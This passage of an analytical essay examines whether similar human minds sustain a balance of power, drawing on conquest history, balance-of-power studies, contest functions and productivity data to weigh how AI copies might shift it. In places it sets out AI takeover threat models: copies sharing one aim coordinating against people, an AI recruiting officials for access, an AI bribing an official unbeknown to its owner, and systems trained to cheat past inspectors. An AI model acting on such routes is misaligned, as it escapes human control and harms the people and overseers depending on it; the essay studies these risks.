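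An emulation's owner would save it in its most alert and productive state. For each short task, the owner would start a fresh copy from that state and delete it afterward, so that no copy worked while tired or bored. Shulman thought this might make emulations several times more productive at tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Self-interested emulations would try to escape this treatment, but the members of a superorganism would accept it.

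The same method could produce loyalty. The owner would test the emulation in staged situations and inspect its software to see whom it would obey. Every new copy would start with the same motives as the tested emulation, and frequent deletion would leave little time for experience to change them. Shulman pointed out that a government could fill its army, civil service and police with copies of one loyal mind, and perhaps assign a copy to watch each of its other residents. A dictator who did this would no longer have to fear desertion or plots.

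It might also weaken deterrence. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would have a strong reason not to strike first, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss as temporary, because it could replace its members once it had rebuilt its computers. But the example has only two powers, and a superorganism that had just lost most of its hardware would be an easy target for a third.

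The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that copies would adapt to their different tasks and that there might be no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind. An owner could avoid this problem by repeatedly restarting every copy from a single saved state, but the result would be a generalist that was worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thought that property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits of cooperation more cheaply than shared values could. He accepted that copies of one trained worker would cooperate a little better than strangers, but he expected this to produce somewhat larger organizations, not one that covered the world.

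Current AI systems already resemble part of Shulman's scheme. Many sessions start from the same stored model and end when the job is done, but their first instructions can give them different aims. If two companies use the same model to negotiate a sale, one copy tries to raise the price and the other tries to lower it. Copies can diverge more on longer jobs, because each accumulates its own notes, messages and unfinished plans. Restarting them removes these differences along with whatever they learned on the job.

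Copies with exactly the same motive will compete if each wants to finish its own task and there are too few chips for all of them. They have a common purpose only if they all want the same state of the world, whichever copy brings it about. Training could accidentally produce such an aim, and then every copy would have it, whatever its instructions. The copies would still have to find one another and agree on a plan. Karnofsky did not examine this in detail and said only that they would have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts.

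### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a scenario that combines large numbers with ability and speed. The computers that trained a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work separately or together, and some might have extra training for particular jobs. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

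Amodei's country is a weaker test of the power of numbers than Karnofsky's population, because its members are both faster and cleverer than people. Making copies faster and running more of them both use the same supply of chips. A copy that thinks fifty times as fast as a person needs roughly fifty times as much computation per second as one that thinks at human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at fifty times human speed on 6% of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people at normal speed, which is the population of Amodei's country.

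An owner would choose between fewer fast copies and more slow ones depending on the work. Fast copies are better when each step depends on the last, as in a long proof or a crisis that changes by the minute. A larger number of slow copies can do just as much when the work divides easily, as in checking millions of lines of code. Amodei notes that the physical world may limit how much fast copies gain from their speed. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would turn against people. Amodei does not assume this, because he thinks the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to strange and alien in their motives.

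### Whether anyone needs so many

A company that suddenly gained 300 million remote workers would struggle to use them. Someone would have to divide the work, put the parts in the right order and check the results. Patel proposes letting copies manage other copies, but much of the delay would come from outside the company. A new drug needs clinical trials and a regulator's approval, and a new machine needs parts, a factory and buyers. Li and Bye are themselves unsure whether demand will grow fast enough to keep the coming supply of agents busy. Phil Trammell argues in a report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work may also limit what millions of copies add to research.

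But an organization that wanted power rather than profit could manage with far fewer copies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and many of them were construction workers. At *a* = 0.5, a million copies have about a seventeenth of the capability of 300 million, but are still ten times as capable as 10,000 equally able people. A government could put them to work on code-breaking, weapons design or the control of drones without waiting for customers. It might take over a private company's data centres to do so, especially if it feared that a rival state was about to do the same.

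## The view that the balance rests on institutions, dependence and the spread of ideas

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both expect the side with better or more numerous minds to win. History gives reason to doubt this, because peoples of equal natural ability have often held very unequal power. A few hundred soldiers have brought down empires, and regions of evenly matched states have ended up under a single ruler. Neither would be likely if similar minds were enough to produce rough parity, so where the balance did hold, something else must have helped to keep it.

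### Conquest between equals

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts in 2020, used three historical conquests to argue that a small force can take over a large part of the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. The Spaniard Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatan in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he ruled the Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He told the emperor that he came in peace, took him hostage at their meeting and gave orders through him. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from far richer states, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

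Nothing suggests that Spaniards were born cleverer than Aztecs. If their minds were equal, the formula *q* × *N*^*a* would have predicted an easy Aztec victory. The Aztecs had up to 300,000 warriors at the final battle, compared with the 500 men who landed. At *a* = 0.5, that makes the Aztecs about 24 times as capable.

Steel, horses and gunpowder explain part of the result, but Kokotajlo doubts that they explain all of it. Gunpowder was scarce, armoured men still died in battle, and Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. They would have known the country much better than Cortés, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans had better strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. The Portuguese had spent more than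 a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Hobbes thought that equal time gives people equal experience, but this is true only if they spend it on the same things.

Cortés also had a great deal of local help. He made the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards were at most slightly more than 1% of his army. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasizes the rivalries among native peoples, along with epidemics and steel weapons. Many of these peoples were looking for allies against their strongest neighbour. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* calls a military takeover "a diplomatic process". The conqueror wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next one.

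The weaker groups combined against the strongest power in the region, as the theory of competitive checks predicts, and defeated it. The Spanish then broke their treaties and took control of their former allies as well, so the coalition had replaced one dominant power with another.

Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease largely explained the conquests. He replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had already captured the emperor and been driven from the city, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. Even if the critics are right, disease would be another cause of unequal power unrelated to any inequality between minds.

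Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he picked famous successes. He says perhaps a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. His cases show that conquest between equals is possible, but not how common it is.

### How often balancing has failed

According to *balance-of-power theory* in political science, no state dominates a system of states for long, because the others respond to the threat by building up their strength or forming alliances. The theory originated in modern Europe, and most of the evidence for it came from there. Nine scholars therefore tested it elsewhere and published the results in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), by Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, and in a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth.

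The book's eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities' resistance to Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The contributors examined outcomes and behaviour separately. For outcomes, they classed a system as balanced if it had two or more great powers, and as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it by political and military means. For behaviour, they asked whether the other states had tried to stop the leading one by forming alliances, strengthening themselves or copying its methods.

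The theory failed when judged by outcomes alone. Kaufman and colleagues report that the result "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", where *hegemony* means one state's control over the foreign policy of others. They also looked at how states behaved, because states might have tried to balance and lost.

They give several reasons why states might not balance against a rising power in time, none of which requires that power to have cleverer people. Stopping it benefits every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to the rest. The rising power can pay some of them to stay neutral or change sides. States may also be unsure which neighbour is the real danger, and a state that wants to copy a rival's reforms has to overcome powerful people at home who would lose from them.

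Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares China between 656 and 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815. Both regions had many independent states, frequent wars and shifting alliances, but Europe remained divided while the Chinese state of Qin conquered all the others. Theorists usually expect diminishing returns from expansion, because a growing empire's armies fight farther from home and it has more resentful subjects to govern. Hui argues that rulers can reduce these difficulties. A state with a national army, regular taxes and officials chosen for merit can supply distant campaigns and draw soldiers and revenue from the land it conquers. It can also keep its enemies divided through bribery and deceit. European rulers more often hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold offices, which brought in resources quickly but left the state weaker.

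In the formula, such reforms raise *a* while leaving *q* unchanged. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.55 doubles the capability of a state of a million people. Similar minds therefore offer little protection against a rival that is slightly better organized.

Eight case studies are a small sample, and great empires may have left fuller records than the balanced systems that came before them. But *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009), a review of four books on the subject, also found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international relations. Still, all these dominant states were regional. Rome never conquered the Parthian empire to its east, and no state has ever ruled the world. Similar minds often failed to stop one state from dominating a region, so they are unlikely to be the whole reason why none has dominated the world.

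### Size and diffusion

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, offers an explanation that covers companies as well as states. In *Balance of power* (December 2025), he argues that diseconomies of scale and the spread of ideas to rivals keep large organizations in check. Neither depends on people being equally able.

The limits on the size of old empires seem to fit the first brake. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter suggested that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, broke up within a generation. The pattern is rough at best, since China's Qing dynasty ruled more than 300 million people by 1800. But a ruler whose orders took months to arrive had to trust distant governors, who might rebel.

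Buterin himself says that automation makes coordination easier. An AI system no more intelligent than a good official could read every report from every province, reply in the local language and notice when a governor's accounts didn't add up. Hui's reforms needed many competent, obedient administrators, and an organization could get them by running more copies of such a system. Patel's imagined company, whose AI managers all carry out one plan, would be much less limited by the difficulty of coordination, even if those managers were of ordinary intelligence.

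Ideas could keep spreading between companies even if AI automated work, because AI systems can help followers as well as leaders. A company that wants to catch up can hire people from the leader, study its products and read what its researchers publish, and capable AI would speed up most of this. Buterin worries that proprietary products spread the use of a technology without spreading control over it. A firm that rents an AI model over the internet benefits from the model's work but can't inspect or change it, and is left with nothing if the supplier cuts off access. If every company in an industry rents from the same supplier, they may be evenly matched with one another but all depend on a company that none of them can resist.

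He therefore proposes that governments make diffusion mandatory. Rules could require companies to publish more of their methods, to let competitors' products work with their own, or to let employees leave freely for rivals. This would preserve a check that doesn't depend on equal minds. But if a model can help someone design a dangerous virus, three owners are much easier to watch than ten thousand. The rules would also have little effect on a government that led the field itself, since it would be unlikely to pass a law giving away its own advantage. They would help only if followers could learn to use what they received before the leader had moved far ahead.

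### Law and the need for willing people

Companies also stay in check because the law can punish the people who run them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rats got into one of its food warehouses. He did not run the warehouse himself, but he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined only $250, but under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who knowingly and wilfully certifies false accounts faces up to 20 years in prison. The executive must serve that sentence personally, so the company cannot treat it as a business expense the way it can treat a fine.

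To hold an executive personally liable, the state has to find out what happened and be able to make an arrest. Its investigators don't have to be as clever as the executive. Automation would make their work harder, because prosecutors must often prove what a defendant knew or intended, and an executive who told an AI system to win more contracts may not know that it bribed an official. Courts could hold executives responsible anyway, as in *Park*, which would give them a strong reason to supervise their systems. But this wouldn't deter the systems themselves, and if a system could act outside an executive's control, imprisoning the executive would come too late to stop it.

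The law is weaker between states. Luxembourg's survival is hard to explain by the rough equality of human minds, but legal guarantees didn't protect it either. The great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1867, and Germany still occupied it in both world wars. Luxembourg regained its independence because other countries defeated Germany, and it later joined NATO, a military alliance whose members promise to defend one another. A coalition of this kind could also oppose an AI-run state, provided its members noticed the danger and stayed united.

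Inside a state, nobody can arrest a ruler who controls the police, but the police and the army may refuse to obey. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on demonstrators mutinied the next day, and the tsar abdicated within the week. The mutiny mattered because the government could not do without the soldiers, whether or not they were as intelligent as the tsar's ministers.

Automation most directly threatens this check, which rests on the ruler's dependence on other people. A ruler with reliable armed drones and AI officials would need fewer people to agree, even if each system was no cleverer than the conscript or clerk it replaced. Shulman's army of loyal copies is an extreme version of this. But the machines could preserve the check if their designers made them refuse illegal orders and the ruler could not alter them. Whoever could retrain them would then decide how much the ruler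 could do.

### Knowledge held in common

Katja Grace, in an essay for AI Impacts, questions whether individual intelligence explains human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might spend a whole day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of what Bob has, but mainly the intelligence of other people, who shared their discoveries and passed them on. Bob also benefits from banks, instant messaging and millions of people working together.

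If so, human-level intelligence alone is worth very little. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project still took years even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant mathematician, joined it. She therefore doubts that one system somewhat cleverer than a person could outdo a whole society at making weapons. She expects AI systems to sell their work to others, as people do, and so to add to shared knowledge. The pay would go to their owners. An AI's power would also depend on whether people let it own property, trade or hold office.

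But Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from what humanity has written down. Her argument mostly concerns single systems or small numbers of them. She says that society-level achievements require "a society-scale entity", and the hundreds of millions of AI copies that Karnofsky describes would be such an entity. Their owner could use them for research, keep the discoveries secret and sell only finished services. Shared knowledge would then no longer help rivals keep up.

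The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better technology gives them vastly more power. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety depends less on how capable an AI system is than on what people allow it to do. Owners can restrict its permissions, monitor its actions and build in ways to stop it. People can also use AI tools to increase their own power.

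This would hold even for very capable systems if the restrictions stayed in place. Competition creates pressure to loosen them, since a company whose system must wait for human approval may lose business to one whose system doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes to be worth using. That gives owners a good reason for caution when they pay for the mistakes, as a factory owner does when a machine ruins products. The argument is weaker in a war, where a government may think that waiting for approval is more dangerous than the mistakes the system might make.

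A capable actor may also gain power that nobody meant to give it. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him, but Cortés defeated that force and recruited the survivors. An AI with few permissions might similarly persuade people to help it, and each helper could give it more access. Intelligence is one way to acquire power, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the two are different.

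### Whether equal minds could still be necessary

Defenders of the argument from similar minds can accept all this history and reply that equal minds are necessary for parity but not sufficient. Every house has oxygen, so oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the next didn't, but no house could burn without it. Similarly, organization, weapons, disease and alliances might explain why some peoples conquered others, even if any lasting balance depended on human minds being similar.

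The conquests and the case studies can't refute this, because all of them involved humans on both sides. They show that parity between organizations often fails even when minds are equal, but they include no example of parity between organizations whose minds were very different.

The defenders can add that institutions may also rely on minds being roughly equal. An alliance holds together only if its members can see through attempts to divide them. A court has to understand the evidence, and a rival has to understand an invention to copy it. All these checks might fail together against a far superior mind. A ruler's need for soldiers is different, because even a brilliant ruler with no other means of force would have to persuade them to fight.

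For AI of human ability, the useful evidence comes from cases where minds are equal but rulers' dependence on their citizens varies. Oil-rich states are one example, because a government that lives on oil revenue has less need of its citizens' work and taxes. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that reliance on oil exports was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Even the most oil-dependent government needs human soldiers and officials, so a fully automated state would test the view far more severely.

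Testing this view for superhuman AI would require evidence from unequal minds under working institutions. Researchers could simulate economies of AI agents and independently vary how far the best agent surpasses the rest and whether the weaker agents can communicate, punish it and copy its methods. If the best agent took control whenever its advantage passed a certain size, whatever the rules, rough equality would seem necessary for the balance. If the rules decided the outcome even when the advantage was very large, the balance would seem to depend more on institutions. One weakness of this test is that an agent can't break the rules of a simulation the way a criminal or a conqueror can break the law.

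Inspections of real AI systems would avoid part of that problem. Researchers could take a series of increasingly capable systems, train some of them to cheat, and record how much of the cheating people and weaker AI systems catch when they inspect the work. A gradual fall in the detection rate would suggest that institutions can work across a considerable gap in ability. A sudden collapse once the systems became more capable than their inspectors would support the view that law and oversight had depended on similar minds.

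## How similar human minds are and how much extra ability buys

Judging whether institutions depend on similar minds is hard without knowing how similar human minds are and how much a person or an organization gains from greater ability. Writers on AI disagree about both.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky wrote in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at the low end to Einstein at the high end. He prefers a much longer scale that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, then places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and leaves the rest for minds far beyond any human's. He places the two men so close together because their brains have the same design, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain is much more different from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter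 saw a diagram of this longer scale at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates the argument in a stronger form. In this version, the gap between an average person and Einstein is supposed to be trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee on any objective measure, including performance on various tasks.

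Grace disagrees about performance, and her main example is chess. In her AI Impacts essay, she puts the best human players about 2,000 points above the worst on Elo, the standard rating system. She puts amateur play 400 to 2,800 points above random moves, based on guesses from a question-and-answer website. The human range would be five times as wide as that gap if the gap is 400 points, and somewhat narrower but still not tiny if it is 2,800.

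Elo ratings predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For two different leads this gives:

- *d* = 400: 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91
- *d* = 800: 1/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

Every extra 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. With a gap of 2,000, the weaker player could expect to score about one point in 100,000 games.

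Yudkowsky and Grace could both be right, because they measure different things. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes performance from the effort needed to build a machine that performs equally well. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as a mediocre runner. Similar brains might likewise perform very differently. The page also explains why large differences between people are weak evidence of how hard it would be to improve on the best of them. Each generation has new harmful mutations, which can make some people much less able, just as breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse even if nobody knows how to make it better.

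The time machines took to pass through the human range also suggests how wide it is. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that the first complete chess program, in 1957, played at about the level of a human beginner, with a rating of around 800. It took another 49 years, until 2006, for a program to exceed the highest rating any human had reached. The early ratings are unreliable, but a gap of several decades is some evidence that beginners and champions are not close in ability.

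AI progressed much faster in mathematics. In 2021 OpenAI's best system got almost half of a set of primary-school word problems wrong, and by late 2026 AI had proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. This span took about five years in mathematics and 49 in another field, so its length reflects research methods and spending as much as human minds.

For the balance between organizations, performance matters more than anatomy.

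### Why chess exaggerates

Yudkowsky himself accepts that people can be very unequal at chess. His short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is about Mr. Humman, a club player who gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. That title requires a rating of about 2,400, so Humman would need a rating of about 2,330 to have those odds, and he is nowhere near that good. He insists that all strong players have different strengths, so none is simply better than the rest. After beating him, the master says that Humman must know many things the master doesn't, but not about chess, where one player can be "just better than another".

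Power depends on many abilities, and few people are exceptional at all of them. Suppose a politician's success depended equally on 25 unrelated skills. The average of those skills would vary only a fifth as much between people as any one skill does, because 1/√25 = 1/5. But people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. If the correlation between each pair of skills were 0.3, the average would vary about 57% as much as a single skill. So when people differ widely in each skill, they differ less in overall ability, but still considerably.

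Chess also forbids outside help, but a president who is a poor strategist can hire a good one, and a company can buy a better design. Money, allies and a trustworthy reputation matter too. This is why machines could far surpass people at particular tasks for decades without becoming powerful. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes *Superintelligence* on calculators, chess programs and bats, which interpret sonar better than people.

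### What ability buys at work

Most evidence about the value of ability comes from the workplace. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch compared how much employees in the same kind of job produced (*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, 1990). They adjusted for measurement error and for employees varying less than the whole pool of possible workers. The standard deviation of output, a measure of its spread, was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. It was considerably larger in sales.

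If output follows a bell curve, a worker at the 90th percentile of a simple job produces about 1.6 times as much as one at the 10th. In a highly complex job, the ratio is about 4.2. These differences mostly average out between large organizations that recruit from similar pools. The standard deviation of individual output in highly complex work is about 48% of the mean. If two firms each picked 1,000 people at random for such work, the standard deviation of a firm's average output would be about 1.5% (48% divided by √1,000).

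Higher intelligence seems to raise income only modestly. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. She adds that elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than average, and that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". But pay doesn't fully reflect what ability achieves, since an employer or the public may get most of the benefit of a clever scientist's work. These figures also don't show what a mind well outside the human range could earn.

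Firms differ more than random hiring can explain. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) compares American factories in the same narrowly defined industry. On average, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured labour, equipment and materials. Syverson also cites Hsieh and Klenow (2009), who found average ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

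The size of these gaps is uncertain. Researchers usually know a plant's revenue but not how many goods it made, so a plant that can charge high prices may look efficient. A plant with better-trained staff may also look more productive if the data record only how many people work there. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, found that American plants' original reports varied much more than the edited census data that economists commonly use. The extra variation may be partly real and partly due to reporting mistakes. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, raise a similar doubt about gaps between plants in the ratio of revenue to inputs.

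Even so, a twofold productivity advantage seems common, and it doesn't usually let a firm take over its industry. More productive plants are more likely to survive, but their advantage shrinks. By Syverson's figures, about 60–80% of a plant's lead or shortfall carries over to the next year. If 70% of a lead (measured on a logarithmic scale) carried over each year, a plant twice as productive as average would be only about 12% ahead after five years. Measurement errors probably make leads seem to fade faster than they do. Still, similar people can form organizations that differ greatly in efficiency, and competitors can catch up without any change in the people available to hire.

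### What an advantage buys in a fight

An advantage in business need not be worth the same in a conflict, where one side's gain may be the other's ruin. Economists describe conflict with a *contest function*, which converts two sides' strength into their chances of winning. The most common version in Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, is

*p* = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

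Here *p* is the first side's chance of winning, and *x* and *y* are the amounts of arms on each side. The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness* of conflict. When *m* is low, the weaker side often wins by luck, but when it is high, the stronger side nearly always wins.

| First side's advantage in arms | Chance of winning at *m* = 1 | Chance of winning at *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Twofold | 67% | 89% |
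| Tenfold | 91% | 99.9% |

The Elo formula is a contest function too. With *m* = 1, a 400-point rating lead changes the odds as much as a tenfold advantage in arms.

Whether the weaker sides can combine matters most when conflict is decisive. If a leader with ten units of arms faces ten rivals with one unit each, and all eleven fight for themselves at *m* = 3, the leader has a 99% chance of winning. If the rivals pool their arms, the leader's chance falls to 50%. Defence can also protect the weak. If a defender would win 80% of the time against an equally armed attacker, an attacker with twice the arms would win only a third of the time at *m* = 1, but two-thirds at *m* = 3.

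Nobody knows what value of *m* fits a real conflict, and in 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates. The value surely changes with technology. In *Anarchy* (2005), Skaperdas suggests that *m* was higher for the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

The variables *x* and *y* also measure arms, and a more capable society doesn't necessarily have more of them. In Skaperdas's simplest model, two countries divide their resources between guns and butter, and the winner of a war takes all the butter. The more productive country gives up more butter for each gun, so it makes fewer guns. If it is four times as productive and *m* = 1, it makes half as many guns as its rival and has a one-in-three chance of winning. Skaperdas mentions the peoples of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer and more settled states, but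 he warns that the result doesn't always hold. It depends on the productive country being better at making butter but no better at making guns, so an AI with the same advantage in both wouldn't have this weakness.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer asked when rivals can coexist without a ruler. He used "anarchy" to mean a system in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them, and thought it could be quite orderly. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) concluded that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (*m* is low enough) and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

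A simplified example shows why *m* matters. Two sides with arms *x* and *y* fight over the same territory every year. They divide it in the ratio *x*^*m* to *y*^*m*, and each spends the same share of its income on arms for the next year. If one side starts with four times the arms and *m* = 0.5, its lead falls to two to one in the first year and 1.4 to one in the second. If *m* = 3, even a 10% lead grows to 33% in the first year, 2.4 to one in the second and about thirteen to one in the third. Once *m* exceeds 1, almost any inequality eventually destroys the balance, however similar the two sides' minds are. The loser may drop out sooner if it can no longer feed its people.

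If Hirshleifer is right, AI could end a balance by making conflict more decisive, even if every side had equally good systems. A weapon that disabled an enemy's defences in minutes, before luck or outside help could save the enemy, might do this.

However, he treated each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, modelled groups whose members would rather leave the fighting to others, and found that anarchy could then remain stable even with *m* above one. Unlike human groups, AI copies that all worked for the same goal might not have this problem. Copying could therefore remove a source of stability even if the copies were no cleverer than people.

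### How far above people a machine can get

Superhuman ability is possible only where people are still far from the best achievable performance. Grace calls this room for improvement *headroom*. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays it perfectly. A fork has little, because its handle and prongs already provide most of its value. But people use very inefficient methods for mental arithmetic, so machines could easily become much better at it. Headroom is also large wherever thinking is the main delay and finishing twice as fast is twice as valuable.

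Difficult tasks can also leave little room for improvement. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would add only about ten days of useful forecasting, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. Wars and political crises may be similarly unpredictable. A superhuman planner might not see much further ahead than a good human one, although it could prepare for more possibilities and react faster.

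Chess programs now play far better than the best humans. TechSpot gives the program Stockfish a rating of around 3,653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever. Ratings for programs and people come from separate pools of games, so the comparison is approximate, but it implies that Stockfish would score about 0.99 points per game against Carlsen at his peak.

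We can convert that superiority into material, though only roughly, because a pawn is worth more in some positions and between stronger players. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, values a pawn at about 200 Elo points, so an 800-point lead would be worth about four pawns. By the usual values of the pieces, that is about a tenth of what each player starts with. The handicap that would let a person win therefore seems fairly modest, but nobody has a comparable figure for war.

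In mathematics, too, it is possible to do better than people have so far, as recent proofs of long-standing problems show. But a computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. A government planning a coup or an alliance usually gets one attempt, against people who hide their intentions and change their plans. Some parts of strategy, such as code-breaking, finding flaws in software and designing some weapons, resemble mathematics because the planner can test a result in private before using it. Superhuman reasoning would probably give the largest advantage in these areas.

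Forecasting is closer to the rest of strategy. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI predictions, found that its superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still more accurate than the best language model it had tested. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models that matched the best human forecasters would make their skill cheap to buy, but would not give anyone a large lead over a government that already employed such forecasters.

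AI is also persuasive, at least compared with ordinary people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people hold short online debates with either a stranger or GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponents, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The human debaters were not skilled negotiators, and changing someone's answer to a survey question is much easier than getting a general to betray a government. People may also become harder to persuade once they know how persuasive AI can be. Grace describes a future in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance, but she says this might happen if AI had little headroom, and she guesses that it has a lot.

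An AI that wanted allies would not have to persuade everyone. Conquerors have overthrown much larger forces by winning over a few discontented neighbours, and an AI could approach thousands of officials at once and concentrate on those who responded. If each official had a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing to help, approaching 5,000 would yield about five helpers, but it would also give thousands of people a chance to report the attempt.

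## What adding more people to an organization yields

The third premise of the argument from similar minds is that each person who joins an organization contributes less than the one before. If so, an organization can't overpower all its rivals just by growing. How true the premise is depends mostly on whether the work can be split up.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The work of designing an airliner is easy to divide. One group can work on the wings and another on the landing gear, and each needs to know only the measurements and loads that affect its own part. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that Boeing's best aircraft is probably far better than the best that any one of its engineers could design. If a design takes 20 million hours of work, one engineer working 2,000 hours a year would need 10,000 years to finish it. Returns to size on such a project increase at first, because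 a hundred engineers achieve little of value until several thousand more join them.

Other work has to happen in order. If a fraction *f* of a job can't be divided, *N* people can finish it at most 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*) times as fast as one person. This is Amdahl's law, inspired by the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computing. When a tenth of the job can't be divided, ten people are at most about 5.3 times as fast as one and a hundred are at most about 9.2 times as fast, but no number of people can be more than ten times as fast.

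People can hardly divide up the work of choosing a single move in a game, which is why Yudkowsky compares strategy with Go. He expects that a company of Microsoft's size would have lost to the world champion in 2010, when no program could yet beat the top professionals. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, adds that a company that hires the best players in the world still plays only as well as they do.

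### A champion against a crowd

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against the World Team, a group of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four young experts recommended moves, the team discussed them on a forum, and it played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

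In its chess game against Kasparov, the crowd played far better than its average member, largely by following one person. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, collected everyone's analysis and kept it up to date, and the World Team chose the move she recommended every time from the 10th move to the 50th. Grandmasters and chess programs also helped the crowd, and Kasparov read its forum, so the game was not a clean test of what adding people does.

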